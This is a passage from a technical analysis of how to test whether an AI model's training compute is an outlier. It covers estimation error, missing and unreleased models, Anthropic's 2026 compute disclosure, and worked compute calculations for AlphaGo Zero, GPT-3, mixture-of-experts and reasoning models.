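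A model that isn't an outlier among models from all fields may still be one within its own field. ResNeXt-101 fell just short of the cutoff in the mixed group, but it used more than 100 times as much compute as Sevilla and colleagues' trend line for vision models indicates for May 2018. Someone studying vision would want to know why, even though a Go program had used far more. Researchers should choose the field before running the test, since almost any model is exceptional in a narrow enough category.

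Any of these tests needs a stricter cutoff when a researcher searches a whole database for outliers. Roughly 550 notable models have a compute figure. If their residuals followed a bell curve, about 12 would be more than two standard deviations above the line by chance, and fewer than one would be more than three above it. A cutoff of two standard deviations may be enough to test one model chosen in advance, but not the most extreme model found by a search.

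### GPT-6 Astra and the previous record

Another test compares a record-setting model's training compute with the previous record. This takes only two estimates and doesn't require modeling how compute is spread across models, but it has to allow for the time between the two releases. According to Epoch AI, Lohn (2023) defined the frontier in a related way, including only models within 10% of the previous record. Epoch AI considers this definition more sensitive to outliers than a top ten, since one very large model can exclude all others until their compute catches up.

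The table compares four records with the growth expected at five times a year, Epoch AI's current rate for frontier language models. The rate is only a rough guide for 2017, when the largest models were not language models.

| New record | Previous record | Months between | Ratio | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | GNMT | 4 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 | Gemini Ultra | 14 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
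| Grok 4 | Grok 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4 | 14 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, is the only one that jumped far ahead. That result depends on counting the simulated games, as AlphaGo Zero's Z-score did. With Epoch AI's lower figures, neither AlphaGo Master nor AlphaGo Zero set a record, because GNMT had already used more compute than either. Grok 3's ratio uses Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The June 2025 figure of 4.6 × 10^26 would raise the ratio to 9.2, still close to the expected growth.

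GPT-6 Astra is unusual among record-setting models mainly because it exceeded the previous record by so little. Its ratio amounts to growth of only 1.7 times a year. The 90% interval for the frontier trend is four to six times a year, which would have given a ratio between 5 and 8.

Only a large error in the compute estimate would make GPT-6 Astra an outlier. If the model had used three times as much compute as estimated, the largest error Epoch AI allows for a "confident" figure, the ratio would be 5.6, still below 6.5. If it had used ten times as much, the ratio would be 19 and the model would be an outlier. If there was an undisclosed training run larger than Grok 4's, the ratio would be lower, because GPT-6 Astra would have beaten the true record by less.

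When training compute varies widely, the largest model will use far more than the typical one, even if it isn't an outlier. Among 50 models drawn from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, the largest would on average use more than 800 times as much compute as the typical model. An outlier also need not be the largest model. For example, ResNeXt-101 used 18 times as much compute as any other notable model of its year, but far less than AlphaGo Zero's record.

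## Checking that an apparent outlier is real

Statistical tests for outliers assume that every compute figure is accurate. A model can appear far above the trend because its compute estimate is too high, because its compute was counted differently from that of other models, or because the dataset lacks figures for other large models of its time. A researcher should rule out these explanations, starting with the quickest to check, before investigating why the model used so much compute.

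### Compare the gap with the error

If a model appears to have used ten times as much compute as its peers, the true gap is still fivefold if the estimate is too high by a factor of two, but there is no gap if it is too high by a factor of ten. The table shows what Epoch AI's confidence labels imply for a model that appears to be ten times above the trend line.

| Label | Error either way (90% interval) | Range for the true gap | Best guess |
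|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 to 30 times above | 9 times |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 0 to 2 orders of magnitude above | 7 times |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3 times below to 310 times above | 5 times |

The best guess is always below ten because more models lie near the trend than far from it. An apparent tenfold gap is therefore more likely to be a smaller gap plus an overestimate than a larger gap plus an underestimate. If the errors and the true residuals both follow bell curves, the correction is:

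best guess = apparent residual × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the true spread around the trend line, about 1.3 orders of magnitude, and e is the standard deviation of the estimation error. For a speculative estimate, e is about 0.9, so an apparent residual of 1 (a factor of 10) shrinks to 0.67 (a factor of nearly 5). The correction matters most at the top of a ranked list, where estimates are more likely to be too high.

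When two models are compared, the errors in both estimates affect the ratio. The ratio of two independent "confident" estimates could be off by a factor of about 4.7, and that of two "likely" ones by a factor of 26. ResNeXt-101's 18-fold lead over the other notable models of 2018 is therefore larger than the possible error if both estimates are "confident", but not if both are "likely". Errors that both estimates share cancel out. If an estimator assumed 30% utilisation for two runs that both achieved 40%, their ratio would still be right.

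### Count the model and its peers by the same rule

Some choices about what to count change a compute estimate more than any ordinary estimation error does. Counting the simulated games changes AlphaGo Zero's figure by a factor of about 300, and using total instead of active parameters makes DeepSeek-V3's figure 18 times larger. Recalculating the model and its nearest peers under each reasonable rule shows whether the model is an outlier under all of them. If it isn't, the finding should include the condition, such as that AlphaGo Zero is an outlier if the simulated games count.

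Several recent language models can share the same pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Epoch AI counts the older model's pretraining towards each new version, so one expensive run could produce several apparent outliers, which a researcher should count as one event.

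The number format also affects the total. Most recent chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two developers could use the same chips for the same time, at the same utilisation, and get totals that differ by a factor of two. Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so the choice of format will matter more for models trained on them. The format can easily move a model across a cutoff, though it can't explain a hundredfold gap.

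### Look for the missing models

GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute, but about half of the notable models that Our World in Data counted have no estimate. If the models without estimates were a random half, the largest model with an estimate would have a 50% chance of being the largest overall. The true chance is probably lower, because many of the models without estimates are the newest leading ones.

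Missing models also distort the baseline. Suppose a year has five models of 10^24 FLOP and five of 10^26, and the developers of four of the larger ones publish nothing. The fifth then appears to be a lone outlier at 100 times the median compute. With all ten models included, it is at ten times the median, calculated on a log scale, and four other models used as much compute.

To check whether missing compute figures affect the result, a researcher can list the model's contemporaries whose training compute is undisclosed, give each a low and a high plausible value, and repeat the outlier test with both. If the model is an outlier in both cases, the missing figures don't change the conclusion. Each developer's resources and the size of its earlier training runs help to set the plausible values.

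Public databases lack some large models because their developers haven't released them, so a record in a database covers only the models that outsiders know about. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a chart on which Anthropic revealed three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model was the strongest that Anthropic was using internally, and it scored well above any model the company had released. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November.

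### Allow for how models become notable

A high training cost is enough to make a model notable, while cheaper models have to qualify in other ways. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them at very high cost. If all 20 qualify but only 5% of the other 980 do, the notable set contains 69 models, and 29% of them are very expensive, compared with 2% of all the models trained.

This selection makes large runs look more common than they are. It also raises the baseline, so a model's distance from the trend for notable models is smaller than its distance from the typical trained model. Both distances can be useful, but a researcher has to say which population the claim is about.

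The low-compute models in the set are also unusual, because most were included for their success. The set includes the original Transformer because it was influential, but leaves out thousands of other models from 2017 that used similar compute. Anyone who compares the achievements of low-compute and high-compute notable models will therefore underestimate how much compute helps.

One test is to remove the models that qualified as notable only on cost and fit the trend again. Llama 2-70B, for example, would stay in because it also meets other criteria. Another is to fit the trend to every model with a compute figure in Epoch AI's database, whether notable or not. If the verdict on an outlier changes under either test, it depends on the selection rules. Neither test includes failed models that nobody documented.

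### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

All these checks require the people estimating compute to know roughly how wrong they could be. Developers rarely publish the figures that would test this for leading models, but Anthropic published a partial figure on 4 December 2026.

On 22 November, during a debate about how to slow AI development if it becomes too fast to control, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed using it to set shared limits. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan responded with the losses of Anthropic's models and argued that total training compute had become a much worse guide to capability than loss, because better algorithms had produced most of the recent gains.

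In this response, Kaplan gives 10^26 FLOP as the upper limit for most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less, and public estimates had typically been too high.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted the same information on X. McCandlish was also the source of the clarification, relayed by backslashN, that the totals include post-training. This rules out the simplest objection, that Anthropic had moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and left it out of the count.

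According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, partly because regulators use compute to decide which models their rules cover.

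Anthropic did not give a total for any model or say which models were above 10^26 FLOP. "Most" is also a weak claim, because the year's releases include smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which could make up much of the majority even if all the largest models were above that limit. The more informative claim is that at least some of the models that advanced the frontier were below it.

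Kaplan did not say whose estimates were too high, or by how much. The disclosure covers only 2026 releases, so it is not a direct check on Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025. Epoch AI does not appear to have responded publicly by 5 December.

An earlier correction was also downwards. After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Anthropic contacted him to say that it would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the correction. Two corrections are not many, but random errors would be as likely to need correcting upwards.

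A company can spend heavily on compute without doing any unusually large training runs, because it also needs compute to serve users, run experiments and produce synthetic data. Inferring a model's training compute from its developer's budget could therefore easily give too high an estimate. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $140 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's spending.

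### How Nesov revised an estimate

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the limit that Kaplan gave. After Kaplan disclosed the limit, Nesov worked out which assumptions could have been wrong.

The estimate had to be consistent with the model's price. The estimator uses the price and an assumed profit margin to estimate the developer's cost per token, then infers the number of active parameters (N) from that cost and the utilisation of the chips that serve users. An assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters gives the number of training tokens (D). The final revised compute figure is 6 × N × D. The table shows the assumptions before and after the revision.

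| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60 to 70% | About 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

None of these changes is larger than a factor of two, except the last. They add up because an error in model size counts twice. If D is a fixed ratio r times N, the formula becomes:

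C = 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

Overestimating the number of parameters by 44% makes the compute estimate 2.1 times too high. Doubling the ratio of tokens to parameters as well makes it about 4.2 times too high. The hardware figures give nearly the same answer, since half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second, perform a quarter of the operations in the same time.

Nesov also considered keeping the old token ratio and halving the model's size, but then the chips serving users would have had to run at only about 30% utilisation to fit the price. Nesov preferred to spread the error over several assumptions. The reconstruction is plausible, but Nesov chose the numbers to fit a limit, and other combinations would fit it too. Anthropic has not confirmed that any particular Opus model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that versions 4.5 to 4.8 were,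 and possibly 5.0, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were trained with more.

Estimates for those larger models may have the same faults. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, starting from 300 megawatts of power. The commenter assumed this would run the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips, which can perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second in total. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. With half the chips and 16-bit numbers, as in Nesov's revision for Opus, the same calculation gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

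Nesov lowered a forecast for Anthropic's next large model by the same factor of four, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Estimates that share an assumption tend to be wrong together, so agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right. Before treating several estimates as confirmation of an outlier, a researcher should count how many independent measurements they are based on.

### When efficiency looks like compute

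Inferring compute from capability mixes up two things:

inferred compute = true compute × efficiency relative to peers

Suppose a developer gets four times as much capability from each operation as its peers do. If it trains a model with 2.5 times the usual compute, an estimate based on capability will put the figure at ten times the usual amount, creating a false outlier at the top. If it uses a tenth of the usual compute, the estimate will be 40% of the usual amount, hiding a real outlier at the bottom. The same method underestimates an inefficient developer's compute, so even its largest run may look ordinary.

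Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may be hidden low outliers of this kind. If one of them matched GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks, an estimator would probably assign it a similar amount of compute, about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least nine times too high. The model would then look typical of the leading group, even though it used far less compute.

The losses both companies published show how much scores can change without a better pretrained model. The table gives the losses and scores that 机器之心 reported. The scores are from Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

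| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses can only be compared within a company. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out, the capability scores also come from different test settings. Even so, scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models with no change in loss, and OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss. Reinforcement learning explains much of these differences. It also takes compute, but the amount can't be determined from the scores.

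The relation between compute and ability can also change quickly within one company. Nesov thinks that new pretraining methods in 2026 may have given Anthropic the equivalent of three times as much compute. If he is right and Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a model of the same ability trained with the new methods would need only 10^26 FLOP.

Estimates inferred from prices have the same weakness as those inferred from scores. If a developer serves its model less efficiently than the estimator assumes, or earns a higher margin, its model will appear larger than it is, and the squared term in the formula magnifies the error. Researchers testing for outliers should therefore leave out figures inferred from scores or prices, or at least check whether their conclusion depends on them. They can't divide the Claude estimates by a standard correction factor, because Anthropic disclosed only an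 upper limit for most of its models, not the true totals.

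## Finding causes in the architecture and training method

If an outlier passes these checks, the training method is a good place to start looking for why it used so much compute, because developers often publish their methods even when they keep their costs private. Some methods run out of data or stop improving the model after a modest amount of compute, while others keep improving it as compute increases.

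Comparing an outlier with an ordinary model one factor at a time shows which part of the method is unusual. For a network that learns from separate examples, the total is roughly:

training compute = examples × FLOP per forward pass × (3 + g)

The 3 represents learning from an example, which takes one forward pass and a backward pass that requires about twice as much arithmetic. The g is the number of forward passes needed to create the example. It is zero for data that people produced, such as photographs or web pages, and was about 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero.

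### How AlphaGo Zero made its own data

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely by self-play, that is, on games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The parameters are random at the start of training, so the moves are too.

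The program doesn't simply play the network's favourite move. It first runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the result to update its averages for the moves that led there. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of:

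Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation so far after that move, P is the probability that the network first gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as N grows, so it favours moves that the search has rarely tried.

After 1,600 simulations, the search has usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

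### The AlphaGo Zero calculation

DeepMind trained a smaller version for three days and a larger one for 40 days. The larger one is the outlier. Its compute depends on how much arithmetic the network needs to evaluate one position, which follows from the layer sizes. Nearly all the work takes place in 78 layers that each apply 256 filters, three points wide and three high, at each of the board's 361 points. Every filter reads 256 numbers at each of the nine points it covers, so one layer takes:

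361 × 256 × 256 × 9 = 2.13 × 10^8 multiply-adds

One evaluation takes 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP, based on 78 layers and 2 FLOP per multiply-add. The remaining layers add less than 0.1%. Some calculations use 3.4 × 10^10 because the paper's main text mentions 40 residual blocks (pairs of layers), while the methods section describes 39 and a single extra layer.

The program played 29 million games. Assuming 200 moves per game, generating them took:

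(29 × 10^6) × 200 × 1,600 × (3.3 × 10^10) = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

To learn from the games, DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time:

(3.1 × 10^6) × 2,048 × 3 × (3.3 × 10^10) = 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Generating the games therefore took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them, or 99.8% of the two combined. DeepMind also tested the network after every 1,000 updates by having it play 400 games against the best earlier version. These tests added up to about 1.2 million games and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 20 times the compute used for learning.

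The paper doesn't give the average length of a game, so the figure of 200 moves is an assumption. The rules allowed up to 722 moves, but the program resigned 90% of clearly lost games. An average of 150 moves would give 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 250 would give 3.8 × 10^23.

The calculation also assumes that every simulation needs a new evaluation, which makes the estimate somewhat too high. A simulation that reaches the end of a game needs none, because the rules decide the winner. The larger version kept a table of positions already reached, and after each move it kept the relevant part of the search tree. If the 1,600 simulations include those carried over from the previous move, the true number of evaluations could be considerably lower.

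Two other estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of the new result. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure derived earlier from GPT-3, 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, lies between that and the new result.

Epoch AI's much lower figure of 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP almost certainly leaves out the compute used to play the games. It is almost exactly the compute for learning alone, and the two match exactly if each evaluation takes 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP.

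The hardware described in the paper can mislead anyone estimating training compute. Silver and colleagues mention a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but they used it only for the finished program's matches. At the stated 0.4 seconds per move, one such machine would have needed more than 70 years to play 29 million games. Playing them in 40 days would have taken about 670 machines running continuously.

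The paper lists 64 graphics chips for the learning. A total of 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP over 40 days comes to 2.9 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. OpenAI assumed about the same rate for the K80, a common graphics chip of the period, so the hardware supports the count of learning compute.

### Why the total was so large

AlphaGo Zero's network is a type of ResNet, the image classifier from 2015. OpenAI published enough detail about ResNet to compare the two models' training runs factor by factor.

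| | ResNet | AlphaGo Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per forward pass | 2.3 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^10 | 1.5 |
| Examples processed in learning | 1.5 × 10^8 | 6.3 × 10^9 | 41 |
| Compute for learning (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 60 |
| Compute for generating data (FLOP) | 0 | 3.1 × 10^23 | – |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 29,000 |

AlphaGo Zero's network was ordinary, but it processed 41 times as many examples, and the search multiplied its total training compute by almost 500. If it had played the same number of games with one evaluation per move instead of 1,600, the total would have been about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, similar to some other notable models of 2017, but it would probably have learned much less from those games.

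Self-play also removed the limit that a fixed data set imposes. ResNet's developers went through the same 1.2 million images 128 times, and more passes would eventually have stopped helping. A Go program can always play another game, and the games get better as the program does. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave this as a reason to do without human knowledge, which may be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable.

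Silver and colleagues tested the value of self-play by training a second network with the same architecture on human games from an online Go server. This second network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Master used the same search and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and features designed by people. It still took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the absence of human data did not cause AlphaGo Zero's high compute. Both programs, however, ran search inside the training loop.

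Self-play games are also easy to spread over many machines, because one game doesn't depend on another. OpenAI considered this kind of parallelism the main reason training runs could grow so much in 2016 and 2017. In the two years before, developers had usually added chips by giving each one a share of a larger batch of examples, and the benefit shrank as batches grew.

All this allowed AlphaGo Zero to use so much compute but didn't require it to. A smaller version took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the same calculation, a twelfth as much, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then chose to train a larger network for longer.

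Later programs also needed much less compute. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang says that KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, cut the compute for training a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang isn't certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. If the factor of 40 is relative to AlphaGo Zero, KataGo took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly as much as ImageGPT.

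### Other game programs

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also learned largely from games they generated themselves, but neither used a tree search to choose its moves, so their compute went to other parts of the method.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of 12 agents. Three were main players, one for each StarCraft race, and the other nine were trained to find and exploit weaknesses. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. The corrected estimate for the league is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the total calculated above for AlphaGo Zero. One agent's share is 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than the translation model GNMT used in 2016. It makes sense to count all 12 because the main players needed the others to improve, but AlphaStar's rank depends on that choice.

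Self-play doesn't always produce an extreme outlier. OpenAI Five learned through self-play, but it is one of the models that Sevilla and colleagues could have put on either side of their large-scale boundary. Compute also depends on how much the program searches before each move, how many agents the developer trains, and how long they play.

Some game programs used unusually little compute. Sevilla and colleagues removed models for low compute, including those for poker, Hanabi and hide-and-seek, and note that the removed models often came from fairly new areas of research. They give no individual figures. A likely explanation is that the first good result in a new field has no strong rival to beat, so a small training run can be enough to make a model notable. But the type of game can't be the whole explanation, because their list of borderline large-scale models includes another poker program,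 Libratus.

Game-playing programs also stopped setting compute records. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models above 10^23 FLOP, but no game program reached that scale after 2021. Developers have little reason to train a larger Go program once one has beaten every human and every other program, while language models have no such end point.

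### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how a model will improve as its developer adds compute, parameters or data. In January 2020, a team including Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, published scaling laws for language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 four months later. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues fitted this relation to models of different sizes:

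L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.90, a reduction of about 10%. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

A scaling law makes a very large training run less risky. A developer can first train a series of smaller models that together use a small fraction of the planned compute, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of the full run. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on each token. Without the scaling law, OpenAI would have had little reason to expect the extra size to improve performance enough to justify it.

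The scaling law alone doesn't explain why GPT-3 used so much compute. It predicted the model's loss, but not which tasks the model could do or whether anyone would pay for it. Because the curve is smooth and shows no sign of levelling off, it can justify a training run of any size, so the size a company chooses depends on its budget and expectations.

Developers still use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for this purpose. Loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so the forecast covers a smaller part of training than it did in 2020.

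The transformer architecture also encouraged larger training runs. LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before 2017, read a text one token after another. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes larger runs practical because far more arithmetic units can work in parallel. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs also grows with scale, which gave developers a reason to do larger runs.

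### Balancing parameters and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training data, because training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. The 2020 scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that, for the same increase in compute, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Their results suggested training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

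GPT-3 had only 1.7 tokens per parameter. With D = 20 × N, the formula for compute becomes:

C = 6 × N × (20 × N) = 120 × N²

At a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have been enough for a model with 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. Training all 175 billion parameters at that ratio would have taken 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times what OpenAI used. Two models of the same size can therefore differ about tenfold in compute just because their developers followed different rules for how many tokens to use per parameter.

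*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

The supply of text can also limit a run at the new ratio. If D is fixed, the largest run at 20 tokens per parameter is 0.3 × D² FLOP. A developer with 15 trillion tokens could use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP before the ratio fell below 20, and one with twice as many tokens could use four times as much compute. Repeating data, adding images and generating synthetic text all raise the limit, but language models pretrained on human text still face a constraint that AlphaGo Zero did not.

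Many developers deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A smaller model trained on more tokens can match a larger one and takes less compute to run.

Suppose that a model with 50 billion parameters needs 5 trillion tokens to match one with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion.

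| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Compute to process 30 trillion tokens for users (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Total (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |

The smaller model takes 25% more compute to train, but it saves compute overall once users have put more than 3 trillion tokens through it. A company that expects many users therefore has a reason to use more compute in training.

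Developers can train a model on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 90 times what the ratio would suggest for a model of that size and almost as much as Llama 2-70B. That is unusually high for a model of its size, but not for one released at that time. A researcher who estimated its compute from its parameter count alone would underestimate it.

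### Mixture of experts

The training compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on how many parameters are active for each token, not on its total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters. The two models were trained on similar amounts of data, so Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, still did about as well on many benchmarks.

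This makes the mixture-of-experts design a plausible cause of low outliers. It can't be the only cause of DeepSeek-V3's low training compute, because DeepSeek-V3 also learned from the output of another model, whose training compute isn't included in DeepSeek-V3's total. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress by a developer with limited access to advanced chips. That limit would have given the company an unusually strong reason to save compute.

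A mixture-of-experts design doesn't have to lead to smaller training runs, because a developer can use the saved compute for more experts or more data. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, but only 22 per total parameter. The Chinchilla ratio comes from models that use every parameter on every token, so it is unclear which figure to compare with it. A high number of tokens per active parameter is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained a mixture-of-experts model for unusually long.

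### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 generate much of their own training data by attempting tasks. A program can check the answers to many of these tasks, such as mathematics problems or coding exercises with tests. As in self-play, the data don't run out when the human examples do, and many machines can generate attempts at once.

The resemblance to AlphaGo Zero is only partial, though.

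| | AlphaGo Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A model pretrained on human data |
| Source of the score | The rules of Go | A correct answer, a test or a grader |
| Source of harder challenges | An opponent that improves equally fast | New tasks from the developer |
| Forward passes to generate data | About 1,600 per move | Usually 1 per token |
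| Share of compute for generating data | 99.8% | 25% if training uses every attempt |

A language model's starting point is closer to that of AlphaGo Master, which also began with human examples. The more important difference between language models and Go programs is the supply of tasks. As a Go program improves through self-play, its opponent improves too, but a language model that can solve every task in its training set learns nothing more from them. The developer then has to find or write harder tasks, so the supply of tasks replaces data as the limit on training.

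Generating a token is usually counted as 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it as 6, so generating data takes a quarter of the compute if training uses every token. The share rises if the developer discards attempts. If training uses only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 FLOP for every 6 spent on training, or 77% of the total. AlphaGo Zero's share was still much higher, because a search that evaluates 1,600 positions for each move takes far more compute than generating one token after another.

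Reinforcement learning can still make a training run much larger. At 8 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token, it uses as much compute as pretraining once the model has generated three-quarters as many tokens as it was pretrained on. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 11 trillion rollout tokens, or 1.1 billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Grok 4's training compute may already have been split almost equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

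The returns appear to have been good enough to justify more spending. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of AI capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed. It dated the change to April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common, but this is not strong evidence against reasoning models as the cause, because its method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

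### Better algorithms can shrink runs or enlarge them

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A better algorithm lets a developer reach that level with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. Training runs have kept growing, even though better algorithms could make them smaller, because leading developers have mostly pursued higher capability and increased their compute as well.

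Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress in three steps. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then measured how capability rises with compute among models trained in the same way, using three generations of Meta's Llama models:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k was 0.168 on average, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Finally, they calculated how fast b had risen among the most capable models, which was 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

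e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9, or about 6

At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 3 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k. The factor is 4 a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that an algorithm helps equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

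Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, so better algorithms account for a little over half of the improvement and more compute for the rest. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that scaling up accounted for about two-thirds of the progress in language models over the previous decade. Kaplan more recently judged that algorithms now dominate, which is consistent with a shift toward algorithms.

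*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a much faster rate, 16 to 60 times a year. It compares models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model, and includes gains from post-training.

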